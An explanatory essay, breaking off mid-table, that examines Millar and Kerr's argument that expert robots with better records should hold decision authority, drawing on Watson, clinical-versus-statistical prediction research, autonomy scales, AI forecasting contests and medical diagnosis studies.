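# Can an expert robot's demonstrated performance justify handing it decisions?

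## What is an expert robot, and what would be handed over to it?

An expert robot is a machine that does a well-defined expert task better, on average, than the average human expert. It need not have a body. Many of the systems people argue about are programs that take in a scan, a set of test results or a question and return an answer. Once such a machine has outperformed the experts on the cases so far, whoever runs the hospital or owns the car has to settle who should decide the next one. The experts could carry on as before, consult the machine and then make up their own minds, or let its decision stand.

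Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, and Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, gave the term this meaning. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* (2016), a chapter they had presented in draft at a 2012 conference, they argued that once the evidence favours the machine, people will find it hard to justify staying in charge.

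Their first example is Watson, a computer that IBM built to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. Three contestants hear a clue, race to press a buzzer, and lose money if they answer wrongly. In a match broadcast in February 2011, Watson beat the show's two most successful players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. CBS News reported that Jennings wrote "I for one welcome our new computer overlords" next to his last answer.

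According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), Watson used many separate algorithms to propose answers and score the evidence for each, and a learned formula to combine the scores into one confidence figure. It pressed the buzzer only when that figure cleared a threshold. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) gives the figures behind its best-known mistake. In the category "U.S. Cities", players had to identify the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero. Watson answered Toronto with 14 per cent confidence, just ahead of the right answer, Chicago, at 11 per cent. Normally it would have stayed silent, but the final round requires every player to answer.

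### The definition, piece by piece

Millar and Kerr call a robot an expert when strong evidence shows that it can consistently perform a well-defined set of tasks that people associate with human expertise, and that its results are on average better than the average human expert's. They model this definition on the doctorate, which professors grant once a student has convinced them that he or she can write papers, argue and spot important problems at an expert's level.

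The best evidence that Watson was an expert at *Jeopardy!* comes from testing before the broadcast, not from its televised win. A player can bet everything on a single clue, so the weaker player can easily win a match or two, and Ferrucci and colleagues warned beforehand that a small number of games gives no statistically meaningful measure of how well the system answers questions. The team analysed nearly 2,000 old games and found that winners typically got to answer 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and were right on 85 to 95 per cent of those. Jennings, during his run of 74 straight wins, got to answer 62 per cent and was right on 92 per cent of those. The team then tested Watson on clues drawn at random from past shows because, as Ferrucci (2013) explained, people choosing by hand might unconsciously have favoured clues that suited the machine. In the autumn before the broadcast, Watson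 also played 55 sparring matches against winners of the show's Tournament of Champions, according to Inside Science. By late 2010, Gianchandani reports, it was consistently playing in the winners' range.

A robot's consistency depends on its cases staying the same. When one of IBM's scientists sorted Watson's test clues by date, the team found that the same machine did worse on clues from after 2002, when Jeopardy! had made its questions more playful.

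IBM and the show's producers made Watson's task better defined by agreeing to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound and clues that the host had to explain, but the task still mixed several skills. In a 15-question practice round in January 2011, Watson won $4,400, $1,000 more than Jennings, though none of the three players got an answer wrong. CNNMoney's *IBM's Jeopardy supercomputer beats humans in practice bout* (2011) noted that the margin seemed to come down to speed on the buzzer. If so, Watson did better than Jennings by ringing in first, and someone who then consulted it without a buzzer would be relying on a superiority that the round had not demonstrated.

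A robot that is better on average can still make mistakes that a human would not, such as Watson's answer of "Toronto" in the Jeopardy! category "U.S. Cities". Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right nine times out of ten where the human tends to be right seven times. Over a hundred cases, the robot makes ten mistakes and the human thirty, but the two averages don't show whether the human would have made the same ten mistakes, and the human might have got all ten of those cases right.

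A system can outperform the average human expert and still be worse than the specialist who would otherwise have taken the case. Millar and Kerr's examples also use inconsistent standards. They compare Watson with the best players alive, but they compare the driverless car with the average driver, who is not an expert. They do ask that the car outperform that driver by a margin experts have agreed on in advance.

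When they wrote, the best examples they had were a quiz machine and a prototype car. By 2026, the legal scholar Amelie Berz could start an article from the observation that AI systems increasingly outperform clinicians in specific diagnostic tasks. Her article, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, asks what duties follow for doctors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes delegation to AI agents, programs that carry out whole jobs on a user's behalf, as an increasingly prominent way of using computers. The diagnostic systems are natural candidates for the definition, but the agents fit it badly because they work from vague instructions across an open-ended range of tasks, and a track record requires a clearly defined task.

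### Why "expert" and not "tool"

Beyond their point about performance, Millar and Kerr argue that "tool" is the wrong word for a machine like Watson. A factory robot that welds joints repeats the movements its engineers gave it, and they treat any unexpected movement as a fault. Watson's programmers, however, could read every line of its code and still not know what it would answer, which Millar and Kerr describe by saying that the code "underdetermines" the behaviour.

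The idea comes from research on human experts. The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to repeat one another's experiments, and found that the published methods, and even the lab notes, were usually not enough. The scientists had to work alongside somebody who already knew how to do it. Collins and Robert Evans call the missing part tacit knowledge, meaning the things people can do without being able to state the rules. Millar and Kerr see a weak counterpart in Watson. People mark its answers right or wrong, the learning algorithms adjust, and Watson gains an ability that nobody wrote down. Millar and Kerr do not credit the machine with desires or understanding.

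During its development, Watson kept failing to name a month when the category was "Months of the Year", so David Ferrucci, who led the project, had the team add a rule that the answer must be one of the twelve months. The rule then prevented Watson from answering "Ramadan" to a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar. The team gave up on hard rules like this one, so Watson could also answer with a Canadian city under "U.S. Cities".

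Millar and Kerr's case is weaker where they trace Watson's unpredictability to inputs that could in principle span the whole, constantly changing internet. The machine that won the quiz was self-contained and could not search the live web. Its learned weighting of evidence is probably enough to make its answers hard to predict, but unpredictability is not a sign of expertise. Nobody can tell what a weather simulation will forecast by reading its code, whether the simulation is good or bad.

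One objection to calling a robot an expert is that experts can explain themselves. Millar and Kerr grant that patients and colleagues constantly ask doctors for reasons, but they treat giving reasons as one display of expertise among several, not as the test of it. In their view, a doctor is an expert because of training, acceptance by other doctors and a demonstrated ability to make appropriate decisions. Watson displayed its top three answers with a confidence for each, which they count as a thin sort of explanation, but they think its success rate matters much more. That seems right about what makes somebody good at a task, but explanations also help other people notice that a particular case may be one of the bad ones. When Watson answered "Toronto" with 14 per cent confidence, anybody who saw that figure had grounds to doubt the answer without knowing any geography.

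Whether an expert robot is called a tool matters less to the question of who decides than the chapter suggests. People defer to tools all the time, as when a cook trusts the kitchen scale over how heavy the flour feels. The label matters more in law. Product liability works well when a tool has a defect, but a system like Watson can give a harmful answer even when nothing in it is broken.

### From advice to a decision nobody reviews

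"Handing over a decision" can mean several things. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels between full human control and full automation, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints. A shorter scale is enough here. Suppose a patient asks to renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets, and the surgery has a system with a better record on such requests than the average doctor.

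1. The system recommends renewal. The doctor reads the recommendation and decides.
2. The system fills in the prescription, which goes to the pharmacy only if the doctor signs it.
3. The system will send the prescription at five o'clock unless the doctor stops it first.
4. The system sends the prescription at once and tells the doctor afterwards.
5. The system sends the prescription at once, and the doctor hears about it only by asking, or never.

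As long as the doctor must sign the prescription, the doctor decides, however good the system's advice is. The five o'clock deadline reverses the default, so the system's decision stands if the doctor is busy with another patient. This is delegation, because the system has authority to decide, although a person can still step in. If the prescription goes out at once, the surgery has given up control, because no one reviews the decision before it takes effect. The patient may already have taken that day's tablets by the time a notice arrives, though the notice may still help with next month's.

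The system and its record are the same in all five arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts software agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It argues that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. For example, they can have a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple job. A better record is therefore not enough reason by itself to choose one arrangement over another.

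A single scale also leaves out some options. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* calls the Sheridan and Verplank list "mind-limiting" because it treats more automation as less human control, even though designers could aim for high levels of both. The surgery might let the system renew prescriptions without review, except for pregnant patients and anyone whose last kidney test is more than a year old. The doctors would then control the policy without looking at each case.

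Hardly anyone in this debate objects to a robot giving advice. The dispute is about whether a system with the better record should have the authority to decide, and whether a person should keep the power to overrule it. Millar and Kerr concentrate on cases where time is short, such as an emergency admission or a car in heavy traffic. The human expert may have time to disagree with the machine but not to work out which of them is right, so a veto becomes a guess about which to trust. In those cases, they want the robot to hold decision-making authority. Ferrucci, describing the medical system his team was building after the quiz, instead pictured it laying out evidence for people who would "ultimately make a decision". Kerr later co-wrote a more cautious paper with Froomkin and Pineau, *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), which proposes that malpractice law require meaningful participation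 by physicians, partly because a medical system that learns mostly from machine-made diagnoses could go wrong without anyone noticing.

A system can also be given the authority to decide without having to answer for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. In the surgery, both could easily remain with the doctor, who would face any complaint about a prescription the system sent. Millar and Kerr argue for transferring the authority, but concede that existing ways of assigning responsibility do not easily fit such a transfer.

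### Evidence-based practice

Millar and Kerr's further reason comes from evidence-based practice, the principle that professionals should base their decisions on what systematic research has found to work. They cite *Evidence based medicine*, a short editorial in the *British Medical Journal* in which Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) asked doctors to make conscientious use of the best current research in treating individual patients. To judge whether a treatment does more good than harm, Sackett and colleagues preferred randomised trials, in which chance determines who gets the treatment, and above all systematic reviews of several such trials. They noted that keeping up with general medicine would have meant examining 19 articles a day, every day of the year, while British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. Millar and Kerr think machines like Watson can close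 that gap. But Sackett and colleagues also warned that outside evidence "can inform, but can never replace, individual clinical expertise", because somebody has to judge whether the research applies to a particular patient and what that patient wants.

Millar and Kerr quote the editorial and draw a simpler rule from it: choose the option that the best available evidence suggests is most likely to turn out well. A pharmacist follows this rule when recommending acetaminophen for a high fever. Millar and Kerr call the force of the rule the normative pull of evidence. Sackett and colleagues had in mind clinicians using evidence to choose among tests and treatments, whereas Millar and Kerr apply the rule to choosing who should make the decision.

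## How does the argument from a better record to authority run?

Millar and Kerr don't number their premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. Strong evidence shows that the robot does the task better than the average human expert.
2. When the best available evidence suggests that one option is most likely to turn out well, people ought to take that option.
3. Letting the robot decide and letting the human decide are two such options.
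4. When robot and human disagree and time is short, nobody has anything better to go on than the record.
5. So in those cases people ought to let the robot's decision stand, which means giving it authority and not merely asking its advice.

The argument takes the robot's better record as given, since an expert robot has one by definition. Few people would reject the rule about taking the best-supported option. The steps open to dispute are the claims that choosing a decision-maker is like choosing a treatment and that a person in a hurry has only the record to go on.

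A pharmacist who recommended a drug less effective than acetaminophen would owe the customer a reason, and "it sometimes works" would not be one. Millar and Kerr think a hospital is in the same position if it keeps doctors in charge of a task that the robot does better. But if the customer mentions a liver disease, the pharmacist will recommend something else and will still be following the evidence, because evidence about this customer counts too. In the same way, a doctor who overrules the robot because of evidence about a particular patient is still following the evidence. To rule out such overrides, Millar and Kerr have to show that the doctor has no such evidence or cannot recognise it in time.

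Treating the robot as an adviser may not let a hospital avoid the conclusion, because advice and authority lead to different results only when the doctor disagrees with the robot. If the doctor always gives way in those cases, the robot is in effect making the decision, and if the doctor never does, the advice has no effect. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, make a similar point about a dental school. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't follow both, because it can't both admit and reject the same person. The doctor could still give way in only some disagreements, but whether that helps depends on how well the doctor picks them.

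### Four ways a case can go

Millar and Kerr distinguish four cases, according to whether both experts, only the robot, only the human or neither recommends something that would turn out well. They attach no numbers to the four cases, but their scores of nine in ten for the robot and seven in ten for the human can supply them. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and the other chances follow in the same way. A hundred cases would then look like this:

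| Who is right | Cases | Good outcomes if the robot decides | Good outcomes if the human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Only the robot | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Only the human | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 |

In 66 of these cases it makes no difference who decides. In the other 34, only one expert is right, and that expert is the robot in 27 of them, or about four in five. Tossing a coin to choose between the experts would give 80 good outcomes overall, on average. Somebody who always knew which expert to believe would get 97. A person who can overrule the robot could therefore add at most seven good outcomes, and could lose as many as 27.

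Overrides raise the number of good outcomes only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a doctor overrules the robot in ten of the 34 disagreements, picked at random. The doctor can expect to rescue about two patients and harm about eight, which leaves 84 good outcomes instead of 90. A doctor who was right in six of ten overrides would raise the total to 92.

The assumption that the human and the robot make mistakes independently is convenient but probably false, since hard cases tend to be hard for everybody. If the human fails wherever the robot fails, the robot alone is right in 20 cases, the human alone is never right, and every override does harm. If they never fail on the same case, the human alone is right in ten cases and the robot alone in 30, so the robot is still right in three out of four disagreements. With these scores, anybody who knows only which side of a disagreement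 the robot is on should back the robot, however the mistakes overlap.

Time pressure matters because it limits what else a person can know. When doctors have days to settle on a cancer treatment, they can compare the robot's reasons with their own, and Millar and Kerr consider such disagreements relatively unproblematic. They also set aside plain malfunctions, where people are clearly justified in overruling the machine. But an expert who is about to overrule the robot will usually think its error is plain. Millar and Kerr compare this with a senior physician who disagrees with a much less experienced one. Both may feel certain, so certainty doesn't show which of them is right, but the senior physician's better results are a reason to side with the senior.

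This argument is persuasive when the human and the robot interpret the same facts differently, but less so when one of them has facts the other lacks. For example, an emergency doctor may have no time to review the robot's reasoning but still see at a glance that it has been reading another patient's chart.

### Lucky overrides and mistaken machines

Suppose a doctor overrules the robot and the patient recovers. Millar and Kerr call this moral luck, a term from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams for cases in which people earn praise or blame for things outside their control. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has behaved no better than one who hits a pedestrian. Similarly, the doctor whose override worked chose on the same sort of grounds as a doctor whose override killed the patient, and neither had a systematic way of telling beforehand whether overriding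 the robot would help or harm. The recovery therefore doesn't justify the override, just as it wouldn't justify prescribing the worse drug.

Millar and Kerr go too far in writing that successful overrides are "always cases of moral luck". A doctor who overrules the robot because a nurse has just read out the allergy on the patient's wristband is acting on evidence. If doctors who act on such observations are right more often than not, they have the systematic criterion that Millar and Kerr say is missing. Successful overrides are luck only where overrides in general do no better than guesses, which researchers can check by counting how many overrides were right.

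Millar and Kerr give a similar answer to the fear of a mistaken machine. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in a book on machine morality, suggested that people might hold robots to a higher standard than human experts. Millar and Kerr accept that people may well react this way, but deny that this is a reason to put the human in charge. In the hundred cases above, ten patients do badly if the robot decides, including seven whose cases the human would have got right. Those seven families may learn that a doctor wanted to do something else. If the human decides, 30 patients do badly, including 27 whose cases the robot would have got right. A hospital that delegated can tell the seven families that it followed the better record, but it would have no comparable answer for the 27 if it had kept its doctors in charge.

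### The same argument about formulas

Psychologists were having this argument decades before Watson. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how people will behave. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information and reaches a conclusion. The actuarial method applies a fixed rule derived from recorded outcomes, with no discretion. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had devised an early example for the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. He listed 21 factors, such as a prisoner's age, type of offence and employment history, and counted the favourable ones. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

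In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout (2002) summed up the research as the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling, which says that prediction rules are at least as reliable as human experts given the same evidence, and typically more reliable. Grove and Meehl had found 136 studies comparing the two. The prediction rule was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the expert was in eight, and the two were roughly level in the remaining 64. Bishop and Trout argue that it is recommending "epistemic masochism" to insist that a responsible person use a method one knows is less reliable and harder to use.

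In a later book chapter, *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, Bishop and Trout limited the Golden Rule to social prediction, such as predicting who will succeed in a job or commit another violent crime. They did not soften its implications, writing that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases to a formula that a smart eight-year-old could solve, and then "submit to the child's will".

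Recht argues that the experts lost almost by definition, because of how researchers kept score. Put everybody with identical recorded data into one group. Let q be the share of the group for whom the predicted event happens, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the scores for making prediction p when it does and doesn't happen. If everybody in the group must get the same prediction, the group's average score is

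q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

Once the researchers have chosen S, the best prediction depends only on the frequency q. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 80 of them will keep the terms of their parole. If the score is the number of correct predictions, the best rule based on the files is to predict success for everyone, which scores 80. A psychiatrist interviews the prisoners and names 20 likely violators, eight of them correctly. The psychiatrist has wrongly named 12 prisoners who will keep parole and missed 12 who will violate it, and so scores 76. With 11 correct names, the psychiatrist would score 82 and beat the rule.

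An expert can beat a statistical table by noticing something that is not in the file. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. Anyone who sees the plaster cast should ignore the 90 per cent. Meehl accepted this, but he also wanted someone to record how often the expert's guesses about exceptions were right, and to ignore those guesses if they did worse than the table. He therefore concluded that "always the actuary will have the final word".

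In *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules* (put online in 2022), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argues that professionals have a duty to use a well-validated statistical rule where it does better than their judgement, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction". Many professionals believe that they must exercise judgement when other people's lives are at stake, and some use a rule to educate their intuition instead of replacing it. Dawes considers this mixture of rule and intuition unjustified in psychology.

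Dawes (2005), in *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work*, gives two arguments for that conclusion. One starts from the principle that clients should get the best predictions possible. The other holds that clinicians ought not to attempt what they cannot do, and treats the studies as evidence of what they cannot do. On either argument, a clinician who wants to modify the rule must test the modification as strictly as researchers tested the rule. Dawes calls it "simply unethical" to offer a service on the assumption that clinicians can do better when only their confidence supports that assumption.

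Dawes asks professionals to leave the prediction to a formula, which is less than Millar and Kerr ask. A parole board could accept a formula's estimate that a prisoner has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending and still have to decide whether that is too high to grant parole. A robot with authority over parole would make that decision too.

### What an average says about one patient

Many experts accept that a rule will do better in the long run but deny that it should decide the case in front of them. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes in that person's life will make it certain one way or the other. Bishop and Trout trace the puzzle to Charles Peirce, who asked in 1878 how the fact that 99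 cards in 100 are red can bear on the colour of the next card.

They reply that experts who raise the objection are overconfident, citing an experiment in which people who put the odds that their answers were correct at 100 to 1 were right only 73 per cent of the time. Overconfidence may well explain why experts resist the rules, but not why a frequency should guide a single choice.

Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomised trials in medicine, came closer in 1952. He pointed out that if every patient is unique in the sense the objection requires, then doctors can learn nothing from their earlier patients either, whether they have seen three cases or twenty.

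Grove and Meehl use Russian roulette to defend applying group figures to individuals. A dictator makes a prisoner choose between two revolvers and pull the trigger once. One revolver has one live round and five empty chambers, and the other has five live rounds and one empty chamber. Although the prisoner will do this only once, nobody would call the choice of revolver arbitrary. Even if Allport is right that the position of the cartridges has already settled the outcome, the prisoner can't see their position, so the number of live rounds is the best guide available. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, nobody had significantly improved on his defence since 1954.

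Hospital decisions are harder than the roulette example because a patient belongs to many groups at once, and each group may have a different success rate. Statisticians call this the problem of choosing a reference class, and Grove and Meehl concede that it is a real difficulty. Suppose the robot is right in 95 per cent of cases of common illnesses and in 45 per cent of cases of a rare illness that a tenth of all patients have. Its overall score is 90 per cent. If the doctor is right in 70 per cent of both kinds of case, the hospital should have the doctor take over whenever it can recognise the rare illness, and 92 or 93 patients in a hundred will then do well instead of 90. It would be following the evidence just as much as a hospital that gave the robot every case. The replies to Allport show that frequencies should guide single decisions, but they don't show that the overall average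 is the right frequency to use.

### What the argument takes for granted

Millar and Kerr define the expert robot as the better performer, which assumes that somebody has already made a fair comparison. Making one takes some care. When Grove and Meehl collected their studies, they excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction but the formula had to make one for every patient. Clinicians could have outperformed the formula in those comparisons by skipping the hardest patients.

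The robot's record must also carry over to the place where people want to use it. Bishop and Trout discuss a formula for predicting violent reoffending that researchers developed mainly on psychiatric patients at one Canadian institution. They think it would be reasonable to use it on violent criminals in India, where as far as they knew nobody had tested it, because the alternative is unaided human judgement, which has done worse in comparable settings. In the example with 100 cases, the robot's score would have to drop from 90 to below 70 before a doctor whose score held steady became the better choice. But such drops happen. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

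The case against overrides depends on people having no usable signal that the robot is about to fail. Bishop and Trout report that experts who are allowed to overrule a formula usually see more exceptions to it than there are. But they accept that an expert may do better than a rule by drawing on a well-tested theory, particularly if the theory points to something the rule leaves out. They expect this advantage to be temporary, since somebody can usually build the missing fact into a new rule.

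Counting good outcomes also requires agreement on what a good outcome is. If the robot's ten mistakes did, on average, more than three times as much harm as the human's thirty, the human would be the better choice. Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits to the person in front of them that no actuarial score includes.

Even if all of this is true, it shows only that the robot would make better decisions. Millar and Kerr treat greater competence as enough to justify authority, at least when time is short. In other settings, people distinguish competence from authority. For example, a patient may refuse an operation that the best surgeon in the country recommends.

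In the chapter's conclusion, Millar and Kerr admit that they have given little thought to how people might keep some control alongside a robot that decides, or to why that might be good. They call for more work on ensuring trust and reliability once people have given up control, and say they have barely addressed liability. They also accept that in the early days a human may have to stay in the loop as a fail-safe against egregious errors. That person would need the power to overrule the robot, and the chapter gives no test for when a hospital could take that power away.

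## What must a comparison with human experts show?

Researchers can wrongly conclude that a robot outperforms human experts. A robot may score higher than doctors, for example, because it had prior access to the test answers or because the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up.

Meehl also proposed ground rules for such comparisons in his 1954 book. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, call two of them the most important. The expert and the formula should work from exactly the same data, and researchers should make sure that the formula's accuracy doesn't come from fitting chance patterns in one sample, usually by testing it on new cases. A formula fitted to a hundred patients will look more accurate on those patients than on the next hundred.

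A study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, shows why the human experts and the robot should be given the same data. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then gave each slide an overall rating for severity. The overall ratings were only very weakly related to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but had failed to combine it well.

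Dawes and colleagues report that most researchers guarded against overfitting but often broke the rule that the expert and the formula must work from the same data, usually by giving the expert more. The result is still clear if the formula wins, but if the expert wins, nobody can tell whether better judgement or extra information made the difference. In one study, an intensive-care doctor made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the doctor had also examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting who would leave hospital alive.

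In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians. This advantage held regardless of the clinicians' experience, and it was larger when the clinicians had interviews to go on.

Giving the expert and the machine the same data is the right way to test who combines information better, but a hospital needs to know who will do better with the information each would really have, and a doctor in charge of a case can talk to the patient. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same real patients for conditions such as blood clots, appendicitis and broken ankles. The rules did much less well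 here than in same-data comparisons. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two it also raised more false alarms. The doctors may have done well partly because in 33 of the comparisons they had collected their data in a structured way, which could have made them more careful than usual.

### Which human?

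The comparator is the person, team or practice that the robot is compared with. For a hospital, it should be whoever would otherwise take the case, which at three in the morning may be a tired trainee. The same robot can do better than one comparator and worse than another.

Forecasting is a good place to see this. On the website Metaculus, people and bots give probabilities for future events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date, and earn points once the outcome is in. The cases are always fresh because the answers don't exist yet. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the site's seasonal Cup for the first time that summer. According to the news agency AFP, AI systems took both of the top two places. The order had been unsettled until late on. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among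 the Machines*, shows a person in second place on 20 August, with bots first, fourth and fifth. (De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such bots.)

A place in the Cup depends heavily on who else enters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3 per cent. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on most of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Luck matters too, because a Cup has only about fifty questions, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

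Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between bots and ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, it picked the ten best bots by their results on one set of questions and compared them with the professionals on 99 others, so no bot could get onto the team through luck on the test questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them, and merged each side's forecasts into one.

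For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it).

If the bots gave 80 per cent to an event that occurred and the professionals gave 90 per cent, the bots score about −12. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 over the 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the later result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they averaged −0.26 in the next round. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time.

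That is a statistical tie, but Metaculus warned after the spring round that such a result does not prove the teams are equal. The spring interval is consistent with the professionals being nearly five points better or the bots being more than two points better.

The result also comes from a particular team of bots. When Wilson merged the forecasts of all 274 bots, the combined forecasts scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot. A ministry that bought one bot could not assume it would perform as well as the team.

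So the bots probably meet Millar and Kerr's definition, which requires only the performance of an average expert. A ministry that already has ten professionals on call would see no measured gain in accuracy from replacing them. But few people have such a team, and for most questions the alternative to the bot is somebody's hunch. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that hiring a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

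Forecasters can also be compared with a simple baseline, such as copying a market price. ForecastBench is a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where traders' bets produce a price that works as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the entrants with the market price they had been given. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median of the superforecasters. If both sides can do well by staying near the same price, parity between them is weak evidence that either has much skill of its own. Good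 Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, presses this objection in *Not So Fast*.

### Which task?

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Older medical AI usually takes in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once. MAI-DxO works in steps, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), simulating a panel of experts who decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to revise their working diagnosis.

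The researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these scores:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Very hard, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
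| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system was more accurate than the doctors in every row, but by a shrinking ratio. It was nearly four times as accurate as doctors working from memory, a little over twice as accurate as doctors who could look things up, and 1.7 times as accurate on the kind of patient an emergency department is more likely to see. King and Nori (2025) announced an earlier version in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, with a headline figure of more than four times the doctors' accuracy. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked at the time whether the test rewarded finding rare diseases over recognising common ones. The system's score barely dropped on the emergency cases, which largely answers that worry.

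The doctors in the study worked alone, but a patient with one of the journal's baffling illnesses would normally see several specialists.

The simulation itself is a bigger limitation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori and colleagues, describes the 2025 version. The doctor or the AI starts with a short description of the patient and asks for more information. A second AI system, the gatekeeper, supplies the requested findings from the published case and makes up a plausible result for any test the case doesn't mention. Real patients may forget when their pain started or refuse a biopsy, but simulated ones don't. Every patient in the journal series also had a serious condition, so the test could not show how often the system would send a healthy person for a scan. Nor do the results show whether patients would live longer if a hospital used the system. Microsoft plans a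 study with a Boston hospital in which real patients talk to the system while doctors assess them separately.

Gommers and colleagues got closer to that in a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images, the usual practice there. In the other, an AI system first scored each examination for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

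The researchers then waited to see who developed cancer between screenings. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, at 1.55 per thousand women instead of 1.76. That difference could easily be chance, but the results did show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, which was the trial's aim. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

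The trial gives far better evidence than a simulation about what happens to patients, and it compared screening with AI to the service the women would otherwise have had. But a radiologist still read every examination, so the trial supports giving the AI a large part in screening and doesn't test what would happen if no radiologist looked. MAI-DxO worked on its own but had no real patients. Neither study had both real patients and no doctor correcting the machine, which a hospital would need to see before handing over diagnosis entirely.

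### Which outcome?

To compare harm instead of counting errors, multiply the share of cases that go wrong by the average harm of an error. Suppose a robot makes mistakes in 10 per cent of cases and each costs 5 units of harm, while a doctor makes mistakes in 30 per cent of cases and each costs 1 unit:

Robot: 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 units per case

Doctor: 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 units per case

The robot makes a third as many mistakes as the doctor but does two thirds more harm. This can easily happen when the doctor is cautious, because ordering an unnecessary blood test is a mistake that does little harm.

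One of the studies in the review by Sanders and colleagues shows the choice with real figures. It covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung, of whom about 7 per cent did. Doctors gave their own estimates, and researchers separately applied PERC, a checklist that clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. Converted to a thousand patients, the results come to roughly this:

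| Per 1,000 patients | Doctors | PERC |
|---|---|---|
| Clots missed | 20 | 3 |
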